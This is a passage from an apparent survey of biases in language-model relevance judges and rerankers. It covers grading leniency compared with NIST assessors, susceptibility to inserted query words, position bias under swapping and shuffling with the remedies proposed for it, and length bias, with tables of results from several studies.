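Older models were already known to be influenced by query words. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi and colleagues found that the passages their nine models wrongly labelled relevant contained more of the query's words than the passages correctly labelled irrelevant. Because this is only a correlation, they also inserted queries into irrelevant passages and into strings of random words. Most of the models then gave higher grades, sometimes even to the random words, and GPT-4o was affected least. Models that agreed well with human assessors overall could still fail these tests. Alaofi and colleagues add that word matching influences human assessors too.

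Their results also show that leniency can depend heavily on the prompt. NIST's assessors judged 33% of the passages relevant. GPT-4 labeled 31% relevant when prompted for an explanation, but 57% with a prompt adapted from the one Thomas and colleagues preferred.

Newer open models are still vulnerable to the same trick. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* that inserting the query raised the false positive rate from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B.

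### Leniency in the models of 2026

Frontier models still grade higher than NIST's assessors, though by less than the small models do. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the cheaper Haiku 5.5 grade single passages with the UMBRELA prompt. These are the mean differences from NIST's labels:

| Data | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
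|---|---|---|
| 2019 | +0.11 | +0.17 |
| 2020 | +0.19 | +0.25 |
| 2021 | +0.34 | +0.34 |
| 2022, passages in some run's top ten | +0.27 | not reported |

The prompts partly explain the gap between these figures and those of the small models. Agichtein and colleagues also gave the Claude models some graded examples from other queries and told them what share of passages had received each grade. This should bring a judge's average grade closer to the human average, but both models' averages stayed above it. Adding 16 human labels for the query being graded reduced Sonnet's difference only to +0.25 on the 2021 data.

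Sonnet also made large errors in both directions on the 2019 data, which its small average difference from NIST's grades doesn't show. It gave 24% of the passages that NIST had graded 3 a grade of 0, and 4% of those that NIST had graded 0 a grade of 2 or 3.

There is less evidence on whether query words still sway frontier models. For the query "what is the name of a baby nurse", Sonnet gave a 2, and NIST a 0, to a passage explaining that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse". Sonnet's grade could be a mistake caused by matching words, or a literal reading of an odd query. For a query about the politician London Breed, Sonnet correctly gave a 0 to a passage about a dog trainer called London. Agichtein and colleagues did not insert query words into passages, so these cases do not measure the strength of the effect.

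Disagreement among people cannot explain all of the leniency. In *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts graded legal documents in Portuguese from 0 to 2. GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 then graded the same 812 query-document pairs, each with two prompts. Their average grades were 0.08 to 0.52 above the auditors'. For 360 of the pairs, every auditor who gave a grade gave a 0. DeepSeek also gave a 0 to about three quarters of these, but GPT-5-mini did so for only about half. The models read only the main text of each document, while the auditors also saw its title and summary, which may account for some of the difference.

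Language-model judges can be more generous when a query is vague. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, tested four open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families on the 2019 and 2020 tracks. Given only the query, the models put 71% of the 2019 passages and 63% of the 2020 passages at grade 1 or higher, compared with 44% and 32% for NIST's assessors. When a language model first expanded each query into a description of what the searcher wanted and what should count as relevant, the shares fell to 60% and 51%, which left about three fifths of the gap between the models and the assessors. NIST's assessors also had only the short queries, so missing information does not by itself make a judge lenient.

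### When leniency changes a comparison

Raising every grade by the same amount may not change which system scores higher. In the earlier NDCG example, a system returned passages with grades 3, 0 and 2 and scored 0.94. A system that returned the same passages in the order 0, 2, 3 would score 0.65. If a judge adds 1 to every grade, on a scale that goes above 3, the scores become 0.96 and 0.77. The first system still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.29 to 0.19. Balog and colleagues warn that lenient labels can inflate scores and hide small differences between systems in this way. Over many queries, a uniform shift can reverse a close result, because it shrinks the gaps more on some queries than on others.

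Inflated scores can therefore accompany a mostly correct ranking. Agichtein and colleagues also trained a small model separately for each query, using 16 human labels. On the 2021 data, the model's labels raised the runs' NDCG@10 by 0.14 on average, but the resulting ranking of runs still correlated with NIST's at τ = 0.85. A score based on such labels is not comparable with one based on human labels unless researchers use some human labels to correct it.

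If a judge grades from 0 to 3 and adds 1 wherever it can, passages that deserve a 2 and passages that deserve a 3 all get a 3. A system that returns only passages that deserve a 3 then ties with one that returns only passages that deserve a 2. This mostly affects comparisons between strong systems, because they return the most passages near the top of the scale.

Uneven leniency can change the order more directly. If a judge is generous mainly to passages that contain the query's words, it favours systems that search by matching words. As an extreme baseline, Agichtein and colleagues graded passages by BM25 score alone, handing out the grades in proportions taken from human labels for other queries. This limits how lenient the labels can be on average, but the grades still depend only on word matching. On the 2019 data, the resulting ranking of 36 runs had a τ of −0.56 with NIST's, so about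 78% of pairs were in the wrong order. Sonnet's labels reached a τ of 0.92 on the same runs, so its reliance on matching words must be far weaker. But as the baseline suggests, a judge can have the right average and still favour one type of system, so the mean difference alone can't establish that a judge is fair.

The results of Fernandes and colleagues also provide no evidence that the most lenient judge ranks systems worst. They ranked 15 search systems with each model's labels and compared each ranking with the one from the auditors' averaged labels. DeepSeek with the simpler prompt was the least lenient judge (+0.08) but had the lowest τ for NDCG@10, at 0.81. The most lenient judge was Sabiazinho-4 when it had to give a reason before its grade (+0.52), and its τ was 0.92. These differences in τ are uncertain because the test used only 46 queries and eight of the systems were versions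 of BM25.

The choice of measure also affected τ, which was between 0.79 and 0.87 for precision (the share of the top ten results that are relevant) and between 0.81 and 0.92 for NDCG@10. Precision counted a document graded 1 as fully relevant, so wrongly raising a 0 to a 1 had the same effect as raising it to a 2. NDCG gives a 1 only half the credit of a 2.

Leniency can also make a test collection less useful for systems built later. A judge that accepts most of the pool would probably accept many passages outside it too, but these have no labels, so a new system that finds them gets no credit. Keller and colleagues simulated this by removing the passages that only one team had contributed and ranking all the systems again. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical. When they scored long result lists, the correlation on the 2019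 data was 0.76 with labels based on the query alone and 0.78 with labels based on the expanded description. On the 2020 data, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.91. With NDCG@10, the correlation was at least 0.98 for both kinds of label in both years.

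## The order in which candidates are presented

A model that only chooses the better of two passages gives no grades to inflate, but its choice can depend on which passage comes first. *Position bias*, a form of sensitivity, is a change in the verdict caused only by a candidate's place in the prompt. Tests of position bias keep the same candidates and change only their order, unlike tests of threshold priming, which vary the quality of the earlier passages.

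### Swapping two passages

Pairwise reranking presents each pair of passages in both orders, which also tests for position bias. A model that has to choose will pick either the same passage both times or the same slot both times. If it picks the same slot, it has chosen a different passage each time, so its verdicts contradict each other. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs with contradictory verdicts. A judge that decided every answer by coin toss would have a flip rate of 50%.

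The flip rate doesn't show which slot a model favours. A judge that picks the first slot in both orders on 20% of pairs, and the second slot in both orders on another 20%, has a flip rate of 40% but no overall preference for either slot.

Yu and colleagues ran this test on the four small models whose leniency they had measured. They sorted passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks into best, acceptable and unacceptable according to NIST's labels, and paired passages from different classes, so every pair had a right answer. These are the results, as percentages of pairs:

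| Model | Right in both orders, 2019 | Contradictory, 2019 | Wrong in both orders, 2019 | Right in both orders, 2020 | Contradictory, 2020 | Wrong in both orders, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58 | 32 | 10 | 60 | 24 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50 | 44 | 6 | 54 | 40 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 36 | 8 | 61 | 30 | 8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 51 | 45 | 4 | 54 | 42 | 4 |

Between 24% and 45% of pairs were contradictory. The 24% may be a misprint for 30%, because Llama's 2020 figures add up to only 94%.

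Qwen's flip rate of 45% is close to that of a judge tossing a coin, but Qwen was right on 93% of the remaining pairs, compared with half for the coin. It therefore preferred the better passage in both orders on about half the pairs and chose by position on most of the others. Flips were more common when the two passages had similar grades, but they also occurred on nearly a third of the pairs that matched a best passage with an unacceptable one. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, found the same pattern in a much larger test of 15 judges on chat and software tasks. Position bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the candidates and only weakly on their length.

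Yu and colleagues count a contradiction as a tie, because their prompt gave the models no other way to call two passages equal. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, did allow ties. They had 12 judges compare chatbot responses in seven languages on five criteria, including relevance, which here means how well a response completes the user's request. On average, the judges chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of cases and the second slot in both orders in 4.2%. They kept the same verdict in 64.8%. In most of the other cases, they called a tie in one order but not in the other. The averages hide large differences between judges:

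| Judge | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |

Qwen3-32B had almost no overall preference for either slot, yet it changed nearly a third of its verdicts when the two candidates swapped places. GPT-5 slightly preferred the second slot.

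Mikhailov and colleagues also assigned a position score of +1 when the first slot won, −1 when the second won and 0 for a tie. The average score was highest for relevance, at +0.20, and lowest for naturalness, at +0.06. The relevance result matters most for search, although judging a chatbot's response is a different task from judging a passage.

The favoured slot can also change with the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini compared summaries and chose the second slot in both orders 273 times and the first slot 27 times, the opposite of its preference in PRIMEAPE. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot 794 times and the first slot once. A correction that assumes a preference for the first slot would have made both judges worse. When the judges had to choose, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found flip rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B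 to 53% for DeepSeek V3.1, whose verdicts therefore depended more on the slot than on the content.

### Shuffling a list

Swapping has no single equivalent for a list, because 25 candidates can stand in an enormous number of orders. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, put the candidates in random order many times and record how often a candidate from each input position reaches the top of the ranking:

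Eₖ(p) = the probability that a candidate at input position p ends up in the top k

Random order makes good candidates equally likely to appear at every position. An unbiased reranker therefore puts candidates from each position in its top k at the same rate, k/K, where K is the length of the list. For the top five of 25 candidates, that rate is 20%. If candidates shown first reach the top five 30% of the time, the reranker favors the first position.

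Other tests compare ranking quality across input orders. *ResRank* (2026) reports that its trained listwise reranker did best with BM25's order, worst with that order reversed, and in between with a random order. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found that reversing or shuffling the candidates lowered NDCG@10 on the 2019 queries for all three models tested, by up to 0.131. Repeated runs with the same order gave the same scores, so random variation between runs cannot explain the drop.

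The most recent comparison covers *decision models*, a type of model introduced in September 2026 that writes no text and returns a probability for each possible answer. Gruber (2026), in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, listed up to 100 passages in a prompt, asked which was the most relevant, and sorted the passages by the probability each received. These are the NDCG@10 scores on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims on which BM25 alone scored 0.679:

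| Model | BM25's order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Drex Max v1.1 | 0.525 | 0.180 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 0.787 | 0.657 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.782 | 0.793 |
| Gemini Decision 1 | 0.800 | 0.803 |

A ranker may do worse after shuffling because it was making good use of BM25's order, which contains information about relevance. On a set of biology questions where BM25 scored only 0.181, shuffling made no difference to Perplexity v1.2. Gruber argues that relying on the order does no harm in a normal search system, because the first stage has already sorted the candidates. This holds for the average score if the first stage is good. But a reranker is most useful when it moves up a relevant passage that the first stage placed near the bottom, and a model that relies on the input order is less likely to do so.

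Rankings can also change substantially with little effect on average quality. *SPD* (2026) measures quality as the probability that a relevant passage ranks above an irrelevant one. For a reranker with 32 billion parameters, shuffling the candidates changed this probability from 0.737 to 0.733 on one dataset. Yet across the study's datasets, the model's rankings of the same candidates correlated only weakly when the input order varied (τ of 0.08 to 0.17). They agreed mainly near the top, because the model filled the lower places largely in input order.

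This instability matters when software acts on the scores. A legal search tool, for example, might send every document above a set score to a lawyer. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, had models score 100 candidates in prompts of 20, kept the passages above a cutoff, and repeated this with ten random orders. They measured the overlap between two orders as the number of passages kept in both divided by the number kept in at least one. Five versions of a small model, trained in different ways, differed by at most 0.010 in NDCG@10, but their average overlap ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. GPT-5.4 had the best NDCG@10 of all the systems, 0.468, and an overlap of 0.71.

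Some of GPT-5.4's variation has causes other than position bias. Shuffling 100 candidates moves passages into different prompts, which changes their neighbours as well as their positions. Frohmann and colleagues also couldn't turn off the randomness in GPT-5.4's output, so some scores might have changed even if the order had stayed the same.

### Why position matters

In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trace positional bias to the design of language models, rerankers' training data, and the software that completes the rankings.

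A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token influences the current one. Models tend to give the first tokens in a text a lot of attention even when those tokens mean little, and attention tends to fade with distance. In most language models, a token can be influenced only by what comes before it, so the first passage can affect how the model processes the twentieth, but not the reverse.

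Training can add to the effect. Rerankers usually learn from lists that a first-stage search produced, where most of the relevant passages are near the top, so a model can learn to associate early positions with relevance. If the reranker omits passages from its output, software that appends them in their original order favours the early ones again.

Qiao and colleagues tested whether a reranker's dependence on order comes from its training lists, using a model with 7 billion parameters. When they trained it on lists in their usual order, shuffling the test lists lowered its average NDCG@10 over ten datasets from 0.502 to 0.403. When they trained it on lists that spread each passage evenly over the positions, it scored 0.519 with either test order. Most of this reranker's dependence on order therefore came from its training lists. This cannot explain position bias in general-purpose models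 that were not trained to rank.

All three causes should mostly favour early passages, but some models favour later ones. When Bito and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B, without special training, rank films for users, candidates in early positions reached the top five less often than those in later ones. Their software sorted the films by the probability of each film's label, so no film could be left out of the ranking and appended to the end.

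In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported other patterns after shuffling 20 passages and recording which pairs changed places in the model's ranking. GPT-3.5 reversed pairs from the middle of the list more often than pairs from either end, while GPT-4 reversed pairs near the end more often than pairs near the start. The direction of the bias therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

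### Shuffling and combining the answers

If no single order is fair, a model can rank the candidates several times, with the list presented in a different order each time. Tang and colleagues' version, *permutation self-consistency*, shuffles the list before each ranking. It then looks for the central ranking, the one with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the model's rankings.

Suppose three shuffles of passages A, B and C produce the rankings A-B-C, B-A-C and A-C-B. The table counts the pairs on which each possible order disagrees with each of these:

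| Possible order | With A-B-C | With B-A-C | With A-C-B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B-A-C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| A-C-B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| B-C-A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C-A-B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C-B-A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

A-B-C has the lowest total, so it is the central ranking. It also follows the majority on every pair, since two of the three rankings put A above B, all three put A above C, and two put B above C. Twenty passages have more than two quintillion possible orders, too many to check one by one, so the software uses faster exact or approximate methods.

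Repeated shuffling puts each passage in both good and bad positions. Tang and colleagues prove that the central ranking approaches the true one as the number of shuffles grows, provided that part of every ranking is correct and the errors in the rest are random. Shuffling cannot remove a preference that doesn't depend on position, such as a preference for long text.

Using 20 shuffles of BM25's top 20 passages raised GPT-4's NDCG@10 from 0.609 to 0.649 on the 2019 queries and from 0.578 to 0.625 on the 2020 queries. When GPT-4 ranked 100 passages in sliding windows, shuffling raised the scores only from 0.750 to 0.757 and from 0.704 to 0.710. RankVicuna is an open reranker whose training already included shuffled lists. Shuffling improved its scores on BM25's candidates but slightly lowered them on candidates from a stronger first-stage retriever.

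For pairs, the equivalent is to average the answers from both orders. This treats the slots equally, but it can hide a real preference. Suppose a judge would choose the better of two passages 73% of the time if position had no effect, but it also strongly favours the first slot. It might choose the better passage 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, so the judge seems barely able to tell the passages apart.

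*OSCAR* (2026) found this effect in real judges. When Llama 4 Scout's judgments were averaged over both orders, its measured sensitivity to quality was 54% of the value obtained by modelling its position bias separately. Some evaluation methods give more weight to more sensitive judges, so they would give Llama 4 Scout too little weight.

### Training a model to ignore position

Qiao and colleagues' method, DebiasFirst, corrects the bias during training. It changes the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

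L = Σ log(1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)) / [(i + j) × ω(i, rᵢ) × ω(j, rⱼ)]

The sum covers every pair in which the passage at input position i should rank above the one at position j. The model's scores for the two passages are sᵢ and sⱼ, and their correct ranks are rᵢ and rⱼ. The numerator is large when the worse passage has the higher score. Dividing by i + j gives more weight to pairs near the top.

The *propensity* ω(i, r) is the share of all passages that a biased reranker moves from input position i to output rank r. To estimate it, Qiao and colleagues took 20 passages for each of 3,000 queries, shuffled them ten times, and ran the existing reranker FIRST on the resulting 30,000 lists. Dividing by the propensity is called inverse propensity weighting.

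With 20 positions there are 400 possible moves, and each would have a propensity of 1/400 if position had no effect. Suppose the reranker moves passages from position 1 to rank 1 at twice that rate, and from position 20 to rank 1 at half that rate. A relevant passage at the top of a training list then gets half the normal weight, and one at the bottom gets double. Training therefore gives more weight to the cases that the biased model tends to miss.

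DebiasFirst also uses the training lists described above, which spread each passage evenly over the positions. These are the average NDCG@10 scores over ten datasets, with 20 passages per prompt:

| Reranker | First-stage order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ListT5 | 0.491 | 0.488 |
| RankZephyr | 0.511 | 0.498 |
| FIRST | 0.516 | 0.498 |
| DebiasFirst | 0.524 | 0.520 |

The two parts of the method have overlapping effects. On shuffled input, using only the evenly spread lists or only the weighted loss gave the same score, 0.519. DebiasFirst did worse than RankZephyr when Qiao and colleagues placed the relevant passage in one of the first three positions, where a bias towards early passages helps.

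Frohmann and colleagues train a model to depend less on order. The model scores the same passages in two orders, and the loss penalizes any difference between a passage's two scores. With this penalty alone, the model would learn to give every passage the same score, so the loss also compares the scores from one of the orders with a teacher model's. The method reduces the dependence on order but does not eliminate it. In their test of retained passages, it had an overlap of 0.84, compared with 0.76 for a version of DebiasFirst that they adapted to the task and 0.66 for ordinary training. Averaging the untrained model's scores over ten orders gave an overlap of only 0.71.

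### Hiding the candidates from one another

Changing the model's attention can stop candidate order from affecting scores. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) does this with InvariRank, a reranker for recommendations. InvariRank puts all the candidates in a single prompt but lets each attend only to the instruction, the user's history and its own text. It also gives every candidate the same position numbers, as if each came directly after the history. A candidate's score therefore cannot depend on the other candidates or on its place among them.

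These are the results for lists of 25 films or books, compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same models. τ is the average agreement between rankings of the same list in different orders:

| Model and data | NDCG@10, ordinary | NDCG@10, InvariRank | τ, ordinary | τ, InvariRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, films | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, books | 0.411 | 0.387 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
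| Mistral 7B, films | 0.870 | 0.852 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Mistral 7B, books | 0.462 | 0.417 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Quality fell by between 0.02 and 0.05. With Llama on the film data, separating the candidates without changing their position numbers gave a τ of 0.92, while changing only the position numbers gave 0.54. Bito and colleagues conclude that influence between candidates is the main cause of the problem. But the model with only the new position numbers also ranked very badly, so its low τ may be partly due to failed training.

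InvariRank is in effect a pointwise ranker that handles all the candidates in one call. Ordinary pointwise prompts also avoid position bias among candidates. On SciFact, Drex Max scored 0.793 when Gruber asked about each passage separately, compared with 0.180 for the shuffled list. With Perplexity v1.3, separate questions cost about a quarter more than one long prompt, because the provider charges by the amount of text and most of the text is the passages.

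Whether this gives up anything useful depends on the task. For passage relevance, Frohmann and colleagues found no clear difference between a model that scored passages one at a time and one that scored 20 together (0.466 and 0.459). For questions that need facts from several documents, scoring the candidates together raised NDCG@10 by 0.043. A document's value for such questions can depend on what the others contain. InvariRank's own tests used only recommendation data, so its effect on passage search is unknown.

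### Good results from unstable preferences

The second study by Bito, Ren and He, on preference consistency, uses three measures of stability to compare remedies. Each measure is based on 20 rankings of the same candidates, given in different input orders.

- **Pairwise preference instability** divides the input list into a beginning, a middle and an end. If film A beats film B 90% of the time when A is at the beginning and B at the end, but only 40% of the time when they trade places, the instability for that pair is at least 0.5. The measure is the average over all pairs.
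- **Global preference inconsistency** finds the one ranking that best fits all 20 and calculates the average share of pairwise preferences that contradict it. In the example with A, B and C, the best ranking is A-B-C. One of the three rankings contradicts it on A and B, none on A and C, and one on B and C, so the result is (1/3 + 0 + 1/3)/3 = 0.22.
- **Listwise output consistency** is the average τ between the rankings. In the same example, the three values are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3, with an average of 0.11.

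Pairwise instability is hard to interpret on its own. Each candidate in a pair can appear at the beginning, middle or end of the list, which gives nine combinations, so 20 rankings provide only about two observations of each. With so few observations, the positions of the other candidates can make a pair look more unstable than it is.

Bito and colleagues tested three remedies. Bootstrapping combines the rankings from three shuffles. SGS asks for the best candidate, removes it, shuffles the rest and asks again. STELLA first measures how a model's choices depend on position, and then uses this to correct its choices over several shuffles. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B on lists of 25 films, where the hit rate is the share of lists with a relevant film in the top five:

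| Method | Hit rate | Pairwise instability | Global inconsistency | Output consistency (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.556 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.548 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| SGS | 0.563 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| STELLA | 0.592 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

STELLA had the best hit rate and the least stable preferences with all three models, on both the film and the book data. This is probably because STELLA learns only from the model's first choice in each shuffle, which helps it find one good film or book but provides little information about how to order the rest.

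STELLA also made the chance of a top-five place much more even across input positions. Equal chances are not enough to show that a ranker is stable, because a program that ordered the films at random would give every position the same 20%, and its rankings would agree only by chance.

The remedies differ greatly in cost. The table shows the number of model calls needed to rank 25 candidates that fit in one prompt:

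| Method | Calls per list | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| One listwise prompt | 1 | None |
| Pointwise prompts | 25 | None |
| Every pair in both orders | 600 | None |
| Permutation self-consistency | 20 | None |
| Bootstrapping | 3 | None |
| SGS | 25, one after another | None |
| STELLA | Up to 10 | Up to 18,750 calls to measure the bias |
| DebiasFirst | 1 | 30,000 rankings to estimate the propensities, then training |
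| Frohmann and colleagues' penalty | 1 | Training |
| InvariRank | 1 | Training and a change to the model's attention |

Tang and colleagues found that five shuffles gave, on average, 67% of the improvement that 20 gave. With 100 passages in nine overlapping windows, 20 shuffles of each window take 180 calls. The 20 calls for each window can run at the same time, whereas SGS needs the answer to each call before it can make the next. The methods that require training need the least computation to run afterwards, but someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot use them.

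### Larger models and models that reason

Many of the strongest effects above come from small models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested how the bias changes with model size, from Qwen3-1.7B to the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4. One test moved the correct answer to a multiple-choice question between options A, B, C and D and compared accuracy at each position. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap between the best and worst positions was 57 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2 for GPT-5.2. Another test placed the only document containing an answer at five different points among 20 documents. The gap in English was 7 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2 for GPT-5.2.

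Li and colleagues also ran DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 with long written reasoning before the answer, and describe such models as almost immune to position bias. But they tested question answering, where one option or document is right and the others are wrong. A reranker has to order many candidates of similar quality, the situation in which Shi and colleagues' results suggest position matters most. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, if as many become right as become wrong.

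Results are less clear-cut when models compare chatbot responses. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the win rate of the response shown first was from 50%. The gap was 19 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B and 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study had predicted a gap below 5 points for three models that reason before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this prediction, with a gap of 3.8 points, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did not.

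For passage ranking, the best evidence on recent large models is mixed. When Gruber shuffled 100 passages from SciFact, NDCG@10 did not change for GPT-6 Luna and Gemini Decision 1, even though decision models write no reasoning. But the rankings themselves may have changed, and in Frohmann and colleagues' test, the order of the passages did affect which ones GPT-5.4 retained. Neither study tested the same model with and without written reasoning on shuffled passages, so it is unclear whether reasoning makes a reranker as stable as it made DeepSeek's models at answering questions.

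## Length of the text and where the answer stands in it

A long document can answer more of a query than a short one, so it may deserve a higher grade. *Length bias* is a judge's preference for longer or shorter text minus the preference people show on the same material. If people choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time and a judge does so 65% of the time, the judge's length bias is +5 percentage points.

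### Why documents differ in length

Robertson (1996), in *Hypotheses Concerning Document Length*, gives two possible reasons why some documents are longer than others. Under the *scope hypothesis*, a long document covers more material, and in the extreme case it resembles several unrelated short documents joined together. Under the *verbosity hypothesis*, a long document covers the same material as a short one in more words. Relevance would then not depend on length, but a long document would still repeat the query's words more often, so BM25 gives less credit for matches in long passages. Robertson expects real collections to show both effects.

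Singhal, Buckley and Mitra (1996), in *Pivoted Document Length Normalization*, measured how relevance varies with length. They sorted 741,856 TREC documents by length and divided them into bins of 1,000. Human assessors had found 9,805 relevant documents for 50 queries. The team calculated what share of these fell in each bin, then did the same for the top 1,000 results of a standard search method. Short documents made up a larger share of the search results than of the relevant documents, and long ones a smaller share. A companion article, *Document Length Normalization* (1996), reports that people were more likely to judge longer TREC documents relevant.

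The search method divided each document's word weights by a number that grows with length. Singhal and colleagues adjusted this divisor:

new divisor = (1 − slope) × pivot + slope × old divisor

The pivot is the average divisor, 13.36. A slope of 0.75 changes a long document's divisor from 20 to 18.3, which raises its score by 9%, and a short document's from 10 to 10.8, which lowers its score by 8%. Average precision, a measure of ranking quality, rose from 0.284 to 0.317.

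Part of the link between length and relevance may come from how TREC chose documents for labelling. Suppose a collection has 100 relevant short documents and 100 relevant long ones, but the pool chosen for labelling includes 40 of the short and 80 of the long. The labels will then suggest that long documents are twice as likely to be relevant. Losada, Azzopardi and Baillie (2008), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Document Length and Relevance*, conclude that pools did favour long documents, that this explains the earlier evidence of a link, and that search methods should not be tuned to favour long documents. The problem is smaller when researchers compare a model's labels with an assessor's labels for the same documents.

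### Rewriting a passage at another length

Comparing a passage with a shorter or longer version that keeps its meaning separates the effect of length from that of content. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize and expand passages from the 2019 and 2020 tracks, and kept the versions that the same model judged to have the same meaning as the original. Their four small judges then graded these versions. Summarizing consistently lowered the grades, while expanding raised low grades but sometimes reduced high ones. Rewriting passages in the active or the passive voice had nearly identical effects.

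The summaries are better evidence of length bias than the expansions. Yu and colleagues selected passages by the grade the judge first gave them, so a passage that started at 0 could only stay there or rise, and one that started at 3 could only stay there or fall. Random changes in grade would therefore raise low grades and lower high ones, as the expansions did. Isolating the effect of length would require comparing the expansions with the active and passive versions, which changed the wording but kept the length about the same.

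Some of the changes in grade may also have been correct. On NIST's scale, padding can justify lowering a grade from 3 to 2, because it hides the answer among other text. A summary can keep a passage's main point but drop the date or number the query asked for. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) adds that expanding a text may change its fluency and style even if it adds no information.

Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, tested whether judges could read summaries in place of full documents. GPT-4o wrote summaries of about 80 and 120 tokens without seeing the queries. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B then graded the summaries and the full texts with the UMBRELA prompt. These average grades follow from the published share of each grade:

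| Data | Human assessors | GPT-4o, full text | GPT-4o, 80 tokens | Llama, full text | Llama, 80 tokens | Llama, 120 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2020 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| 2024 RAG track | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.77 | 1.69 | 1.32 |

GPT-4o's average grade fell slightly on all three collections. Llama's results were unstable. On the 2020 data, the shorter summaries raised its average by more than a third of a grade, while the longer ones lowered it.

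The 2024 data provide the most useful test, because the passages from 2019 and 2020 were already short. Judging by total input, summarising removed about 280 tokens from the average 2024 document, but at most a few dozen from the average 2019 or 2020 passage. Summaries of 80 tokens raised the share of 2024 documents that GPT-4o graded 0 from 21% to 26%, and the share graded 3 from 3% to 5%. Both shares may have risen because a summary sometimes loses the answer and sometimes removes the text around it. This is more likely than a simple bias against short text, which should have made 3s rarer.

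On the 2024 data, GPT-4o agreed with the assessors equally well whether it judged full documents or 80-token summaries. Its weighted κ, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.493 in both cases. Using summaries cut the cost of judging about 20,000 documents from $35 to $23, not counting the cost of writing the summaries. On the 2019 and 2020 tracks, GPT-4o's labels ranked search systems about as well from summaries as from full passages, with a τ of at least 0.89 for NDCG@10. But Mohtadi and colleagues had no system runs for 2024, so they could not test the rankings on the one collection where summarising removed most of the text.

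### Comparing judges with people

Mikhailov and colleagues compared 12 judges' preferences for longer chatbot responses with those of human annotators. The two responses in a pair differed by 91 words on average. After an adjustment for ties, the judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%. Ten of the 12 judges chose it more often than people did. These are the differences in percentage points, averaged over both orders of the responses:

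| Judge | Relevance only | All five criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +9.5 | +11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.3 | +9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.2 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5 | +5.3 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −7.4 | −1.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | −7.1 | −2.0 |

Partial guessing could explain the negative figures for the two smallest models in the table, so the figures are not evidence that these models prefer short text. A judge that guessed at random would choose the longer response 50% of the time, about ten percentage points less often than people did. Both models also often failed to give a readable verdict and agreed poorly with the annotators.

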